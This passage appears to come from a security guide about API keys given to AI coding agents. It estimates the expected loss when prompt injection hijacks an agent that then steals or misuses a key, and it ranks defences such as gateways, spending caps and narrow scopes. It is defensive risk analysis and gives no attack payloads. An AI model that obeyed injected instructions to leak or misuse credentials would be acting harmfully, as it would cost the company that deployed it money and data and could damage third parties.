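Suppose attackers reach 200 of the company's agent sessions in a year. Each attack has a 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent, a hijacked agent has a 50% chance of getting the key out, and each stolen key costs the company $20,000. These inputs are invented. They give:

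*200 × 0.005 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000*

If the key has a total spending cap of $50, the last input falls to $50 and the expected monetary loss to $25. The next table changes one input at a time, holding the others fixed.

| Input | Low | High | Expected loss at low | Expected loss at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked sessions | 20 | 2,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of hijack | 0.05% | 5% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
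| Chance the key gets out | 5% | 100% | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss per key | $50 | $200,000 | $25 | $100,000 |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result. Loss per key affects the result most here because it has the widest range, and it is also the input the company controls most. Attackers decide how many sessions to attack, and measured hijack rates range from well under 1% to over 30%, depending on the model and the work. The company can cap the loss per key in an afternoon, and the cap still applies however good attackers become.

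The average also conceals how the losses arrive. The company expects to lose half a key a year, which in practice means no theft in most years and a $20,000 loss in some. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is:

*1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.5)²⁰⁰ ≈ 39%*

Attacks on agents are often correlated, because one injection may work on every session that uses the same model. In the extreme case, there is a 0.5% chance that all 200 attacks succeed and a 99.5% chance that none do. If every session has its own key, a successful attacker gets about 100 keys and the company loses $2 million. The expected loss is still $10,000, but a small company that could absorb a $20,000 loss every few years might not survive a single $2 million loss. If all the sessions share one key, the formula overstates the expected loss because it counts the same loss many times.

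The formula also leaves out harm that is hard to price. In 2016, attackers found an AWS key in Uber's code on GitHub and used it to reach the private data of 57 million people, as *Keys on Doormats* recounts. A $50 spending cap would not have prevented this. A cap also doesn't help when a key gives access to other systems. The credentials stolen in the Trivy and Checkmarx attacks let the attackers send malicious software to other companies, whose losses don't appear in the first company's estimate. For keys like these, $25 is a badly misleading estimate, and the key's scope matters far more than its spending cap.

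The formula covers only theft. A hijacked agent can also misuse a key that never leaves the sandbox, and the same inputs imply one hijacked agent a year.

### Which option to try first

It is safest not to issue a key at all, and agents often receive keys for work they could do without them. The shopping-cart project is public, so the agent can read the issue without a GitHub token, and it can leave its fix for the developer to upload. The refund tests could run against a program that imitates the payment service, although they might then miss a fault that appears only with the real one. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox doesn't need a model-provider key either.

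If the agent does need a key, the next best option is to keep it in a gateway with rules about which requests to forward. If the gateway is secure, the chance of the key leaking is close to zero. The company still has to expect one hijacking a year. If the rules limit the cost of each misuse to $500, another invented figure, the expected loss from misuse is $500 a year.

A company should keep a key in the sandbox only if a gateway can't hold it. The company should begin with a narrow scope and a spending cap, because these limit a hijacked agent as well as a thief. An address restriction or a private key held elsewhere can then stop most thieves, and a short lifetime soon makes any remaining copies useless. For example, if a database password has to stay in the sandbox, the company can create a read-only account and connect it to a copy of the database filled with invented customers, so that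 a thief who gets in finds no real customer data. It can also accept logins only from the sandbox's address and change the password after each session.

This order needn't apply to a key that is almost worthless. If the payments key works only in test mode and can't create other keys, setting up a gateway for it could cost more than any theft would. The company could reasonably leave that key in the project folder and work on protecting its GitHub token instead.
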